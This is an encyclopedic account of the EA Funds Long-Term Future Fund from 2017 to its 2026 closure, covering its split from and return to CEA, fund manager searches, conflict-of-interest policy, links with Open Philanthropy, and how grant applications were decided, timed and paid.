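# Jonas Vollmer's EA Funds updates on the Long-Term Future Fund, 2020–2021

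## EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the separation from the Centre for Effective Altruism

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) is a platform for people who want to give to charity but prefer to let specialists choose the recipients. Donors pay into one or more of four funds, and a small, mostly part-time committee for each fund picks the projects to support. The platform is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started EA Funds in 2017. CEA is a charity in Oxford that runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In 2020 and 2021, the years of Jonas Vollmer's updates, the four funds covered global health and development, animal welfare, the effective altruism community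 itself (the EA Infrastructure Fund, or EAIF) and the long-term future.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for work on global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and above all on risks from advanced AI. It was never a large fund. According to EA Funds, its managers made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or roughly $42,000 each on average. The fund was important to AI safety research because a researcher working alone, or a new project with no track record, could apply without an introduction. Lowe Lundin, who leads the fund's successor, argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. Lundin was raising money when he wrote this, but the LTFF did open when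 few others were funding AI safety.

The managers practised hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed greatly. EA Funds explains to donors that a 1% chance of a $100,000 benefit and a 50% chance of a $2,000 benefit both have an expected value of $1,000, so over many grants the two should return about the same. A donor who accepts this reasoning has to expect that most grants will achieve little and that some will look strange from the start.

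### From one manager to a committee

At first the LTFF had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who worked mainly at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder in effective altruism. Through 2017 and 2018, users of the EA Forum complained that the fund took in donations but rarely made grants. By July 2018 its public record showed one grant, of about $14,000, while more than $1 million remained unspent. Beckstead replied that Open Philanthropy could make most of the grants he wanted, and that he lacked the time to vet small new projects. Many donors had understood the fund to be for such projects. By the time he replied, he had recommended grants that would use up the balance.

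In autumn 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism handed the LTFF to a committee. Matt Fallshaw chaired it, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, joined by Vollmer, who was then at the Effective Altruism Foundation. CEA expected a team to spend more time finding and vetting grants, write fuller explanations, draw on wider personal networks and train more people in grantmaking. It also set fixed payout dates in November, February and June. These changes were a pilot, and the global development fund kept its single manager as a rough control group.

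One commenter on the announcement objected that neither the committee nor its advisers had the research record to judge research grants, and mentioned Vollmer's background in medicine and economics. Fallshaw answered that the committee would consult its advisers and outside experts whenever it did not know enough. This only partly addressed the practical concern, since the committee itself would decide when it needed help.

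CEA came to see the whole EA Funds platform as a distraction from its other work. In its plans for the year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) noted that EA Funds and Giving What We Can, a project whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, focused on donations, while the rest of CEA's work concerned community and discussion. It thought both projects could achieve more with their own staff, and began to consider spinning them off. In July 2020 it hired Vollmer to run EA Funds.

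### The December 2020 announcement

Max Dalton, CEA's executive director, announced the separation in a post on 22 December 2020. The post is also listed among Vollmer's EA Forum posts, under the name Jonas V, but Dalton wrote it in the first person. He praised Vollmer's judgement and his improvements to the funds' processes. Dalton was Vollmer's manager and had hired him five months earlier, which readers should consider when weighing his account.

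Much of what the Centre for Effective Altruism reported about EA Funds in that post concerned complaints that donors had made in 2019.

| Complaint | What EA Funds did |
|---|---|
| Some grants, especially from the LTFF, struck donors as odd | Rewrote the funds' pages to highlight high-risk, high-return grants and grants whose benefits are hard to explain |
| Some donors expected the LTFF to support climate charities | Made clear on the LTFF's page that climate would not be a focus, and let donors give to a separate climate fund run by the charity Founders Pledge |
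| Donors heard too seldom what their money had done | Sent more frequent emails, including regular payout reports (public accounts of recent grants) |
| The funds handled conflicts of interest badly | Clarified the policy and improved due diligence |
| Some grants were out of scope or of low quality | Clarified each fund's scope and drafted guidelines for avoiding harmful grants |

EA Funds also removed the default allocation on its website, so that donors would give to the LTFF only if they had chosen it. It responded to the complaint about odd grants mostly by describing the fund better. Dalton still defended some of those grants, including one for Rob Miles's YouTube channel, which explains AI safety to a general audience. Better description is a defensible remedy for a hits-based fund, since avoiding odd-looking grants would make it a different fund, but it offered donors who disliked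 the grants themselves little more than a clearer warning. When a commenter asked whether the guidelines on harmful grants would become public, the reply was a tentative yes, with a concern that readers might think the funds more cautious than they were.

Donors seemed happier with EA Funds by the end of 2020, when 504 respondents rated their likelihood of recommending it at an average of 8.5 out of 10, up from 7.1 among 535 respondents at the start of the year. But the earlier question was about recommending it to "a friend or colleague", and the later version added "with interests similar to your own". The new wording alone could have raised the score by an unknown amount, because it is easier to recommend a fund for AI risk to somebody who already worries about AI risk. Satisfaction with the grantmaking was 7.5 for the LTFF and 7.3 for the EAIF, compared with 8.2 for both the global health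 and animal welfare funds. Dalton gave no earlier satisfaction figure for the LTFF, but he reported that its last three payout reports had drawn less negative feedback than earlier ones.

Donations to the four funds rose by 45%, to $6.5 million. In its review of the year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported growth of 49%, to $8.4 million between January and November, but this total includes $1.9 million that donors sent through the platform to other organisations. It is hard to say how much of the growth was due to Vollmer. Dalton credited the new leaders of EA Funds and Giving What We Can with a significant share, but also pointed to the general growth of effective altruism and to a popular podcast on which Sam Harris had discussed the Giving What We Can pledge. He also described a marked rise in new donors, but this covered the period to June, the month before Vollmer started.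 Grants did not keep pace with donations. Dalton reported $6.9 million for 2020, compared with $8.5 million through the four funds in 2019.

### What "independent" meant

Independence changed who Vollmer reported to. He reported to Dalton until December 2020 and then, having passed his probation, to CEA's board of trustees, which also oversaw Dalton. CEA's staff continued to provide operational support. Dalton compared the arrangement to that of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that had its own leadership and made its own decisions while remaining part of the same legal entity as CEA. EA Funds was small, with two full-time-equivalent staff and costs of $190,000 in 2020.

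At the time, "CEA" was the name of both a registered charity and the team under Dalton that worked inside it. EA Funds left the team but stayed in the charity, and even the donations it planned to raise for its own running costs would pass through the charity. The charity has since been renamed Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), while Dalton's old team is still called CEA. The separation gave Vollmer freedom to set strategy but left the charity legally responsible for the grants. The fund managers still chose the grants. Vollmer advised them more closely than before, and Dalton thought the advice had improved the outcome in a few cases.

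In the short term the funds were to go on making small hits-based grants. For the longer term Dalton and Vollmer named three models between which EA Funds would try to decide:

- **Small grants.** EA Funds would expand what it already did, probably with more active grantmaking, which means seeking out or starting projects instead of waiting for applications.
- **Financial services for donors.** The example they gave was a low-cost donor-advised fund, an account into which a donor pays money for charity now and from which it goes to particular charities later, with options for investing it in between.
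- **Spreading effective giving.** EA Funds would concentrate on a smooth donation process and engaging content, so that more people tried giving this way.

If none of these models looked promising enough, EA Funds would probably carry on without investing in growth. The models call for quite different staff. A donor-advised fund needs people who know finance and tax law, and could run without anyone who can judge a research proposal. EA Funds' next steps look most like the small-grants model, since within three months it had appointed new managers to expand its grantmaking capacity (EA Funds, 2021).

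### Back into CEA

Vollmer left in early 2022. Caleb Parikh, who posts on the EA Forum as calebp and had earlier worked for CEA as a contractor, succeeded him. The December 2020 structure remained in place under Parikh. In August 2023, in the EA Funds post announcing a separation from Open Philanthropy, he still described the platform as spun out of CEA, with both inside Effective Ventures.

Three months later the trustees of Effective Ventures decided to move every project they hosted into a new independent entity and eventually to wind the charity down. EA Funds therefore had to set up its own legal entity or share one. On 30 April 2025 Parikh and two of CEA's leaders announced that EA Funds and CEA would leave as a single organisation under CEA's name, with a target date of 1 July 2025.

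Their main argument in the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announcement was that setting up and running a non-profit that raises and grants money in several countries is "devilishly difficult". They thought EA Funds was most likely to survive inside an organisation that was already building the necessary systems. CEA also wanted its own fundraising and grantmaking capacity, partly to make the movement less dependent on one large funder. They acknowledged that grantmakers employed by CEA might favour its interests in ways nobody could fully correct, and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money. CEA would also lose some of the focus it had hoped to gain by letting EA Funds go in 2020. As safeguards, they promised that money given to one fund would stay with that fund and that no grant would cover CEA's operating costs. Fund managers would keep recommending grants,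 subject to legal and due-diligence review by CEA much like the one Effective Ventures already carried out.

The merger took effect on 1 July 2025, but the departure from Effective Ventures was delayed, so the merged organisation remained inside that charity for the time being. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), CEA's chief executive gave early to mid-2026 as the new target date. He also described the LTFF as in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire a full-time chair, after which he expected to relaunch it with a new scope and name.

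Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, argued for full-time leadership that spring. He wrote for EA Funds that part-time managers bring expertise and close ties to their fields, but that strategy, donor relations and the search for good projects need someone's full attention. Without it, he said, some applicants had waited too long for an answer. His model was the Animal Welfare Fund, whose annual fundraising rose from about $3 million to $10 million in little more than a year under a full-time head. The increase is striking, but it comes from a single fund in a different field.

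### Closure in 2026

On 11 August 2026, Parikh announced that he and the other managers were stepping back and that the LTFF would close rather than relaunch (the date is from EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). His view of full-time work in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* was nearly the opposite of Watine's. He argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time in contact with research or with building organisations, so they seldom form the deep views that would let them back a good idea everyone else has overlooked. The LTFF had relied on people who did such work for most of the week and made grants on the side, but they now had other things to do that they thought were more valuable.

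Parikh's remaining reason concerned independence. A meaningful share of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex or risky for CEA's reputation, such as grants to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he began adjusting what he would consider to fit what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable trade-off for CEA, but did not want to make it himself. Any charity hosting such a fund would face some version of this problem. The 2020 arrangement had not solved it, because changing the reporting line did not change who was legally responsible for the grants.

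The managers are allocating about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing LTFF applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders allocate money together. About $0.9 million goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day with Lundin as its full-time head. Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, founded Lightcone Commons, and the platform has waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One commenter welcomed the waiver but thought the choice of recipients posed a larger risk, because the field is so small that many of them will be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

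Parikh did not want to pass on the LTFF's name because he thought its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement and a new team would have to earn its own. Giving What We Can, an outside evaluator, also treats the two funds separately. It relied on its 2023 assessment of the LTFF when recommending where to give, but in *Transformative AI Fund* it declines to apply that verdict to the successor. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the LTFF's managers intended to allocate the remaining balance in a last round in late 2026, and an evaluation of the new fund is due in early 2027.

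## How fund managers were chosen

Until late 2020, EA Funds appointed managers to its grantmaking committees somewhat ad hoc and set no limit on how long they served. During 2020 it began consulting the existing managers about a clearer process. This became urgent when the November round brought a record number of applications and several managers expected to leave for other projects, so EA Funds ran a structured search from December 2020 to February 2021. That March, Vollmer and his colleague Sam Deere described the search in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, posted under their forum names (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021).

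Besides adding capacity, Vollmer and Deere wanted fixed terms, which would let EA Funds review each manager's work from time to time without hiring constantly. Clearer expectations might make managers more comfortable voicing opinions that EA Funds or CEA did not share. Vollmer and Deere also hoped to give control of funding to talented grantmakers who did not already have it, for example through a job at a large foundation.

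### The search

EA Funds sought managers for the LTFF, the EAIF and the Animal Welfare Fund. It first asked existing managers, trustees and advisers to nominate people, then sent the nominees the job description and application form and let them suggest others. Sixty-six new candidates applied across the three funds, and some existing managers reapplied.

Candidates then completed work tests or submitted a relevant earlier piece of work, such as one from an application to Open Philanthropy. The tests included evaluating a grant and writing up ideas for active grantmaking. Anyone who wanted to chair a fund also wrote a paper on its strategy. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded each piece without knowing whose it was. EA Funds used interviews, references and internal discussion to settle any remaining doubts.

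Vollmer appointed the managers together with three of CEA's trustees, Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Beckstead, who had been the LTFF's first manager. They recused themselves from some decisions because of conflicts of interest. The new managers received two-year terms, after which they would have to reapply, and the March–April 2021 grant round served as a trial.

Vollmer and Deere said that some of the choices had been hard. A work test could underrate candidates who had a bad day or had never done that kind of work, while informal references could turn the search into an echo chamber. They compromised between the two and were not sure this was right. Experienced candidates also tended to have the least time to offer. Some people did excellently on one test and below average on another, so the committee had to weigh skill at judging grants against good ideas for new projects.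 It gave slightly more weight to judgment, and EA Funds planned to involve the people with the best ideas in other ways. This was an odd choice given that the search was meant partly to encourage active grantmaking, but it was reasonable because the funds had more applications than they could read.

### The new committee

Asya Bergal became chair of the LTFF, with Oliver Habryka and Adam Gleave as fellow fund managers. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, and had worked as a trader and software engineer. Habryka ran LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety. Gleave was doing a PhD on technical AI safety at Berkeley.

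All three had already been on the committee in December 2020, when it had five members. Matt Wage, the previous chair, became an adviser, and Helen Toner left. After a search meant to expand capacity, the LTFF had two fewer regular managers, although EA Funds planned to appoint several more in the following months.

Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger joined the LTFF as guest managers for the March–April round, after a selection process much like the one for permanent managers. Vollmer and Deere hoped that guests would bring different viewpoints, learn to make grants and show whether they would suit a permanent role. But the chair had to spend time evaluating and training them, and the regular managers had to check their recommendations extra carefully.

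The announcement did not at first name the guests. When a commenter asked why their identity was secret, Habryka replied that he did not know either. Vollmer posted the names within an hour and a half. He said they would have appeared in the May payout reports anyway, and that keeping a public list up to date was a bit of a hassle. The scheme served as a trial for permanent seats and led to at least one appointment. Hubinger later became a regular manager, though he had left by August 2023.

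Earlier managers had all been volunteers. Bergal told a commenter that managers could now choose to work as contractors for $40 an hour. By August 2023 the rate was $60, though many managers still worked for free, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), a fundraising post by the LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh. The original rate came to $200 a week for five hours, the minimum the LTFF asked of its managers. That could compensate people for some of their time but was unlikely to persuade anyone to give up other work.

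### The dispute over a private search

Vollmer and Deere gave three reasons for not advertising the fund manager positions. First, managers controlled large, growing sums and saw sensitive data, and EA Funds thought it much harder to judge whether strangers were trustworthy. Second, it believed that managers with wide networks did substantially better, and that its own contacts would probably know the strongest candidates in fields where it already worked. Third, a public search would take more of everyone's time.

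As evidence, Vollmer and Deere reported that candidates recommended directly to EA Funds did substantially better, on average, on the anonymised tests than candidates recommended by other applicants or community members. They did not publish the scores or the size of either group. Anonymous grading makes it unlikely that reviewers just favoured people they knew. But both groups had been recommended by someone, so the result could not show how people answering a public advertisement would have done. An average is also a poor guide when a fund needs only a few people, because a weaker group may still include one of the best candidates.

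Brian Tan, a commenter, accepted the private search for permanent managers but asked for an open form for guest managers. Vollmer replied that if 200 people each spent an hour on the form, the community would lose 200 hours. EA Funds might then appoint about five guests, who would work around 50 hours each, or 250 hours in all. He thought it was probably not worth spending 200 hours to improve the use of 250.

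This comparison should be made in money rather than hours, because a guest's hours help decide where much larger sums go. The LTFF gave away roughly $450,000 a round in 2019 and 2020. If guests influenced that much money, and an applicant's hour was worth the $40 that a manager could claim, the 200 hours would cost $8,000. The form would cover that cost if it led to guests who made those grants just under 2% more valuable, but nobody knows whether it would have found such people.

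Vollmer also argued in the same comment that somebody would have to sort through all the replies, and he thought EA Funds could use that time better by collecting more recommendations. This was the better argument, because for a small staff with a backlog, staff time mattered more than the applicants' hours.

Tan suggested a way to reduce both. Everyone would fill in a ten-minute form, and only the best 10 to 30 would go on to the hour-long application. With 200 applicants, this would take them 43 to 63 hours in total. He thought he had perhaps a 5–10% chance of being as good as the guest managers EA Funds would pick privately, and would gladly spend an hour on that chance, partly to learn what grantmakers look for. Vollmer replied that the idea could be a good one once EA Funds had a faster and more reliable way to screen people. He added that he already knew Tan's work, and that the existing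 process would certainly include candidates as well connected as Tan. Tan could not have known this, and had assumed that nobody would recommend him.

Another commenter, MichaelA, thought Vollmer's reasoning was sound but had a weak intuition that effective altruism organisations in general relied slightly too much on private hiring. He formed this view after organisations had begun inviting him to apply privately, so he was not complaining about being left out.

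MichaelA was more definite about expertise. The LTFF's managers mostly knew about AI and macrostrategy, the study of which broad developments matter most for humanity's long-term future. He thought AI deserved more attention than any other single topic, but not more than half the total. He wanted at least one manager to spend half their effort or more on other subjects, such as biological or nuclear risks. Gooen, and perhaps Eth, met this standard as guest managers. Vollmer and Deere had said that the fund would take outside advice on grants in these subjects, and that they tentatively preferred generalists because the fund received few applications in each field other than AI. Vollmer told MichaelA that he personally agreed and would raise these points in the internal discussion. Linch and calebp acknowledged in August 2023 that the LTFF still had no technical expert in biosecurity.

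### Conflicts of interest

The appointments post referred to a conflict-of-interest policy that EA Funds had not published. A commenter called ofer asked for it in March 2021, and Vollmer hoped to publish it within weeks. After ofer asked again in January 2022, Vollmer posted the current internal draft, explaining that EA Funds was short of staff.

The draft defined a potential conflict of interest as any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgment, or appear to, such as a romantic relationship, a close friendship, a close working relationship or a shared home. Managers had to tell the chair that they had such a relationship, but not what kind it was. They would then normally stay out of the discussion and the vote, and give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. They could still comment on the applicant, as an outside referee might.

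One example in the draft concerned an application for a technical AI safety research grant. The only person who knows the research area well is the applicant's housemate, so if that person steps aside, nobody competent is left to assess the work. EA Funds would consider sending the application to another good grantmaker, but the others are too busy or, in EA Funds' view, lack good judgment. The chair and the executive director would then discuss the case carefully, perhaps consult the trustees or other people, and might make the grant anyway. The reasoning was that an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest could be better than no evaluation or a much worse one.

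A strict ban would penalise unusual research in a field where many people live and work together. But the exception depended partly on EA Funds' own opinion of other grantmakers. Managers also did not have to report conflicts or recusals in the payout reports, so donors could not see how often the fund relied on the exception.

### Bergal's second job

Around the time she became chair, Bergal accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. Vollmer and Deere wrote that they had considered the implications and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides, but did not specify either. Her new job fitted poorly with their aim of finding grantmakers who did not already have access to a large foundation's money.

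Bergal later said that reading the LTFF's applications showed her what kinds of work people wanted to do, and that her experience on the fund led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster and to look into some areas sooner.

EA Funds and Open Philanthropy became closely entangled. Max Daniel, who became chair of the EAIF in mid-2021, joined the same Open Philanthropy team as Bergal in November 2022. Zabel, who had sat on the committee that chose Bergal, supervised them both. She was also on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly advised Parikh as a board member. Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and, for a time, the whole operating budget of EA Funds. Parikh wrote in the August 2023 EA Funds post that some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker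 thought necessary.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed too. Parikh and Open Philanthropy then became keener on having a visibly independent grantmaker. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's staff proposed steps towards a separation, which Parikh announced on 2 August. Daniel stepped down that day, and Bergal planned to step down in October. Parikh would meet a different board member instead of Zabel. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund again while working at Open Philanthropy, although ordinary fund managers could still work there.

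Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a temporary matching offer. For six months, it would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to the LTFF or the EAIF, up to $3.5 million per fund, so donors had to give a fund $1.75 million to secure the full match. The offer excluded the largest funders because Zabel did not want EA Funds to become dependent on another large funder instead. She also warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement of the funds. One commenter wondered whether it was a parting grant to funds that no longer met Open Philanthropy's standards. Parikh took the match as some evidence that Open Philanthropy still considered the funds a better use of the money than its alternatives.

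The LTFF had secured the full match by 21 December 2023, while the EAIF had received $1.3 million of a possible $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy provided two-thirds of each matched gift, a larger share than it had provided to the LTFF in 2022, but other donors now decided how much it paid.

### The part-time committee

Bergal, writing as abergal, published her own assessment of the fund, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), on the same day as the separation. She thought the fund's overall impact had been positive and had no particular reason to think the quality of its grants had declined, but she criticized how it worked. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund alongside their main jobs, and nobody formally managed them. She wrote that even very conscientious people, herself included, found it hard to keep regular hours and track deadlines.

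Fund managers left often, usually to concentrate on their other work. Gleave, Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan had all joined as permanent managers and left by August 2023. This turnover took up Bergal's time, because the time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been on the fund. By that estimate, she spent about four times as long on an application if its evaluator had six months' experience rather than two years'. Managers had also stopped discussing grants much with each other, which Bergal described as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

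Hiring more people was difficult, especially for technical AI safety. Bergal doubted that people doing good research should take on fund work, and admitted that this made her bad at recruiting them. Joel Becker, a commenter, suggested asking for less expertise, since the differences between borderline grants were probably small. Bergal replied that, in her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected a grant she thought very good or missed a serious risk. She could not tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she ended up reading the full applications herself. She was confident that a lower bar would lead to worse grants, but less sure whether faster decisions might make up for it.

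Becker also pointed out that the FTX Future Fund and Manifund, another funder, seemed to have little trouble finding part-time grantmakers. Bergal replied that the job was different because those grantmakers could pick the grants that excited them, in their own time, while an LTFF manager had to work through whatever came in. Gleave had left the LTFF and was making grants for Manifund.

In a reply to Bergal's post, Kagan argued for managers with more time and less expertise. The existing managers, she wrote, had a fair amount of power but very little time and support, so they depended heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. This made known applicants much more likely to get money. The fund easily supported people from effective altruism and the related rationalist community, but was much less likely to spot promising outsiders. New organisations with large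 budgets also took longer to assess, so managers tended to fund individuals or rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. Kagan had left because her duties on the Effective Ventures board took up too much time after FTX collapsed. She did not return, because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

Kagan gave no figures and acknowledged that she had not done the hiring herself, but she had seen the decisions as an insider, and her account is directly relevant to the 2021 search. Vollmer and Deere had wanted managers with wide networks because they seemed to do better. A manager with a few hours a week can use those contacts to learn about an applicant quickly, but this also puts unknown applicants at a disadvantage.

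Later that month, Linch and calebp presented the open application form as a way to rely on formal channels rather than informal networks. The form let anyone apply, but a busy manager could still trust a familiar name. They also defended the part-time model on much the same grounds as Parikh did when the fund closed. They added that direct work matters because grantmakers get little feedback on whether their decisions were right.

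In October 2023 the fund advertised publicly for a full-time chair, with a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. Linch, calebp and abergal (2023), in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, conceded that relying on part-time managers had made the fund less reliable. They estimated that the application would take about an hour, as Vollmer had assumed when he argued against an open form. They planned to interview about 30 candidates and give them paid trial tasks. In December 2025 a commenter asked about the outcome, and the position was still vacant in 2026. The Transformative AI Fund advertised publicly for a second full-time grantmaker when it launched. EA Funds said it cared most about initiative and enough knowledge of AI to hold independent views in that role.

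## How an application was made, decided and reported

Anyone could apply to the LTFF through an online form. By 2021, applicants explained how their project would help, attached a CV and could add confidential details. EA Funds expected most people to spend no more than a few hours on the application.

Vollmer's first call for applications, *Apply to EA Funds now* (Jonas_, 2020), appeared in September 2020. In it, he urged people to apply even if they doubted their chances, since the funds had supported projects whose founders almost did not apply. He also announced that the minimum grant had fallen from $10,000 to $1,000. EA Funds had already lowered it to $5,000 before his tenure, by the time of *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open until June 12th* (2020).

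| Date | Grant sizes considered | Ordinary decisions | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | $5,000 to about $100,000 | Once a round, with rounds about four months apart | Named |
| September 2020 | $1,000 to $250,000 | By mid-November; about five months for late applications | Named |
| February–March 2021 | $1,000 to more than $250,000 | On fixed dates, 26 days after each deadline | Anonymised on request |
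| June 2021 | $1,000 to $500,000, sometimes more | Most within 21 days, all within 42 | Anonymised or none on request |
| November 2021 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Optional |

Three of the 12 grants in EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) were for exactly $5,000, the smallest sum then allowed. After the minimum was lowered, the fund paid $3,579 that November for a study of how long institutions last, and $1,571 in July 2021 for a place at a two-week summer school. Under the old rules, both applicants would have had to ask for more money than their projects needed.

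### What people thought they could not ask for

Shortly before the March 2021 deadline, Vollmer posted a list of grants that people wrongly assumed EA Funds could not make. It included scholarships and teaching buy-outs, in which a funder pays to free a researcher from teaching duties. He thought few graduate students or postdocs knew this was possible.

Vollmer also wrote that, at least for now, EA Funds would consider medium-sized organisations that Open Philanthropy had not seriously considered. EA Funds had made grants above $250,000 and would consider more, although he thought it was better suited to small grants that other funders did not know about or had no time to assess. It could also discuss support over several years. If EA Funds was the wrong funder, for instance because the applicant was a for-profit start-up, it could pass the application to Open Philanthropy, private investors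 or others. He advised anyone unsure whether EA Funds could help to assume that it could.

*July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports LTFF grants of $27,645 for the fees of a master's degree in machine learning and $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI, until then part of Oxford University, as an independent non-profit. The fund also approved a $572,000 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters would estimate existential risks. The LTFF paid $200,000 and another donor paid the rest, so the fund could support a project well beyond its usual size.

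In the comments on his list, Vollmer added that some people who had been turned down repeatedly were vocal about it, which discouraged others. He thought rejections were usually specific to the project and the person, so the same applicant might succeed with another idea. He suggested that founders of new projects ask for generous salaries over a short period and seriously consider stopping if the project failed. He did not think new projects should usually get long-term funding before anyone knew whether they worked. Later in 2021, one LTFF manager invited people who were not planning to apply to send him their ideas in a private message.

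### From first reading to vote

The managers first desk-rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak for a full evaluation. In late 2020 they desk-rejected about 40% of applications. In March 2021 they desk-rejected 33 of 129, or about a quarter (abergal, 2021, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*). In a December 2020 Q&A on the EA Forum (*Long-Term Future Fund*, 2020), one manager gave a local recycling charity as an example of an obvious misfit. He suspected that such applicants sent the same proposal to many funders.

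Each remaining application went to a manager who knew something about the subject. That manager read it closely, often interviewed the applicant or sent questions, and might also read the applicant's earlier work, contact referees or consult outside experts. The manager then wrote a short assessment and proposed a score. Bergal said there was no minimum number of experts to consult. The managers consulted nobody when a case was clear, and sometimes five or more when they were unsure or disagreed.

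A large grant could depend on outside opinions. In November 2020 Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on AI alignment, although he had been unable to fully understand her research agenda. He relied mainly on strongly positive references from researchers at two institutes and from several independent researchers. The fund checked small grants less closely. For the $1,571 summer school place, Bergal noted that Vollmer had met the applicant and formed a good impression, and otherwise trusted the applicant's own view that the course would be useful.

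Bergal also described why applications failed after a full evaluation. Most often, she did not think the project would do enough for the long-term future even if it went well, for example because it addressed a question she thought unimportant. Less often, she lacked evidence that the applicant could carry it out. For example, the project might need an exceptional person, and the applicant might have neither a track record nor a referee she trusted. She did not require people moving into AI safety from other fields to have experience in it, because a small grant to test whether someone was suited to the work might lead to a whole career of good research.

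All the managers could then score the application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact and a negative score meant harm. The fund made the grant if the average reached about 2.5. Bergal told a commenter in 2021 that an application generally succeeded if any one manager was really excited about it. Under the scoring rule, however, that manager's colleagues also had to approve at least mildly on average. If all five managers of the 2020 committee voted and one gave +5, the other four had to average almost +1.9. If those four all gave zero, the overall average would be only 1. With only three voters, as on the regular committee appointed in March 2021, the other two needed to average +1.25.

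The managers disagreed about whether the fund took enough risks. One wrote in the December session that pressure towards safer grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. Another told a donor that the fund was close to risk-neutral, and that it received about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little. Complaints are weak evidence of whether the fund took the right amount of risk, because donors can see the strange grants it made but not the promising applications it turned down.

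### How long it took

In February 2021 EA Funds published deadlines and decision dates for the next six rounds, up to October 2022. Someone who applied by 7 March would hear by 2 April. An application sent on 8 March would fall into the next round, which closed on 13 June, and could wait 123 days, until 9 July, for an ordinary decision. Someone who applied on a random day between the two deadlines would have waited about 75 days on average.

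Urgent cases could already move faster. Vollmer wrote that EA Funds could still help if a project needed money within a month and the next decision was three months away. He thought a project had a high chance of being funded if it would have a very large impact with funding within three days and none otherwise. Four of the 12 grants in the September 2020 report were made outside the normal schedule. Later that year, Richard Ngo also received an off-schedule grant of up to $150,000 for a PhD at Cambridge, because he had applied to the university after its standard funding deadline. But applicants had to know that exceptions existed, and Vollmer had warned in September 2020 that the funds were less likely to approve applications outside the normal cycle.

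EA Funds ended rounds for the LTFF and the EAIF in June 2021. In *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*, Vollmer announced that the funds aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all within 42. Urgent applications might take only a few days. Under these targets, the person who applied on 8 March would probably have heard by 29 March, and by 19 April at the latest.

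The change mainly helped people whose plans did not fit the calendar, since those who had always met the deadlines had waited only 26 days before. One commenter, an LTFF grantee, knew of people who would have applied but found no round open and moved on to work they considered less valuable. Rounds had saved the managers some effort on each application, but the voting system did not require them. The managers compared each score with a fixed threshold instead of ranking all the applicants, so they could decide one case at a time.

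Once a grant was approved, CEA had to check that the work fell within its charitable purposes and would benefit the public more than it benefited any individual. This typically took a week. EA Funds then paid grants in monthly batches, which could add up to 31 days, so the money arrived one to six weeks after the decision, and typically after three and a half. EA Funds thought this was acceptable because most grantees cared more about getting a definite answer than about when they were paid. It could pay within days if a grantee needed the money urgently and returned the paperwork promptly.

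An applicant who got a decision on day 21 and was paid in the typical time would have the money about six and a half weeks after sending the form. With the same payment time, the person who missed the March deadline by a day would have waited about 21 weeks.

Universities and traditional funders often require applications a long time in advance, so one academic asked whether the LTFF would commit money a year ahead. EA Funds said it usually preferred to wait and see how a project developed, but that long lead times in academia were a good reason to decide early. One of the LTFF's evaluators had no objection to funding a project six to 12 months in advance.

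After payment, grantees had to submit progress reports showing how they had spent the money. The managers examined past work in detail when a grantee applied for renewal, but otherwise reviewed grants only informally. Many grants were so small that a proper evaluation would not have been worth its cost.

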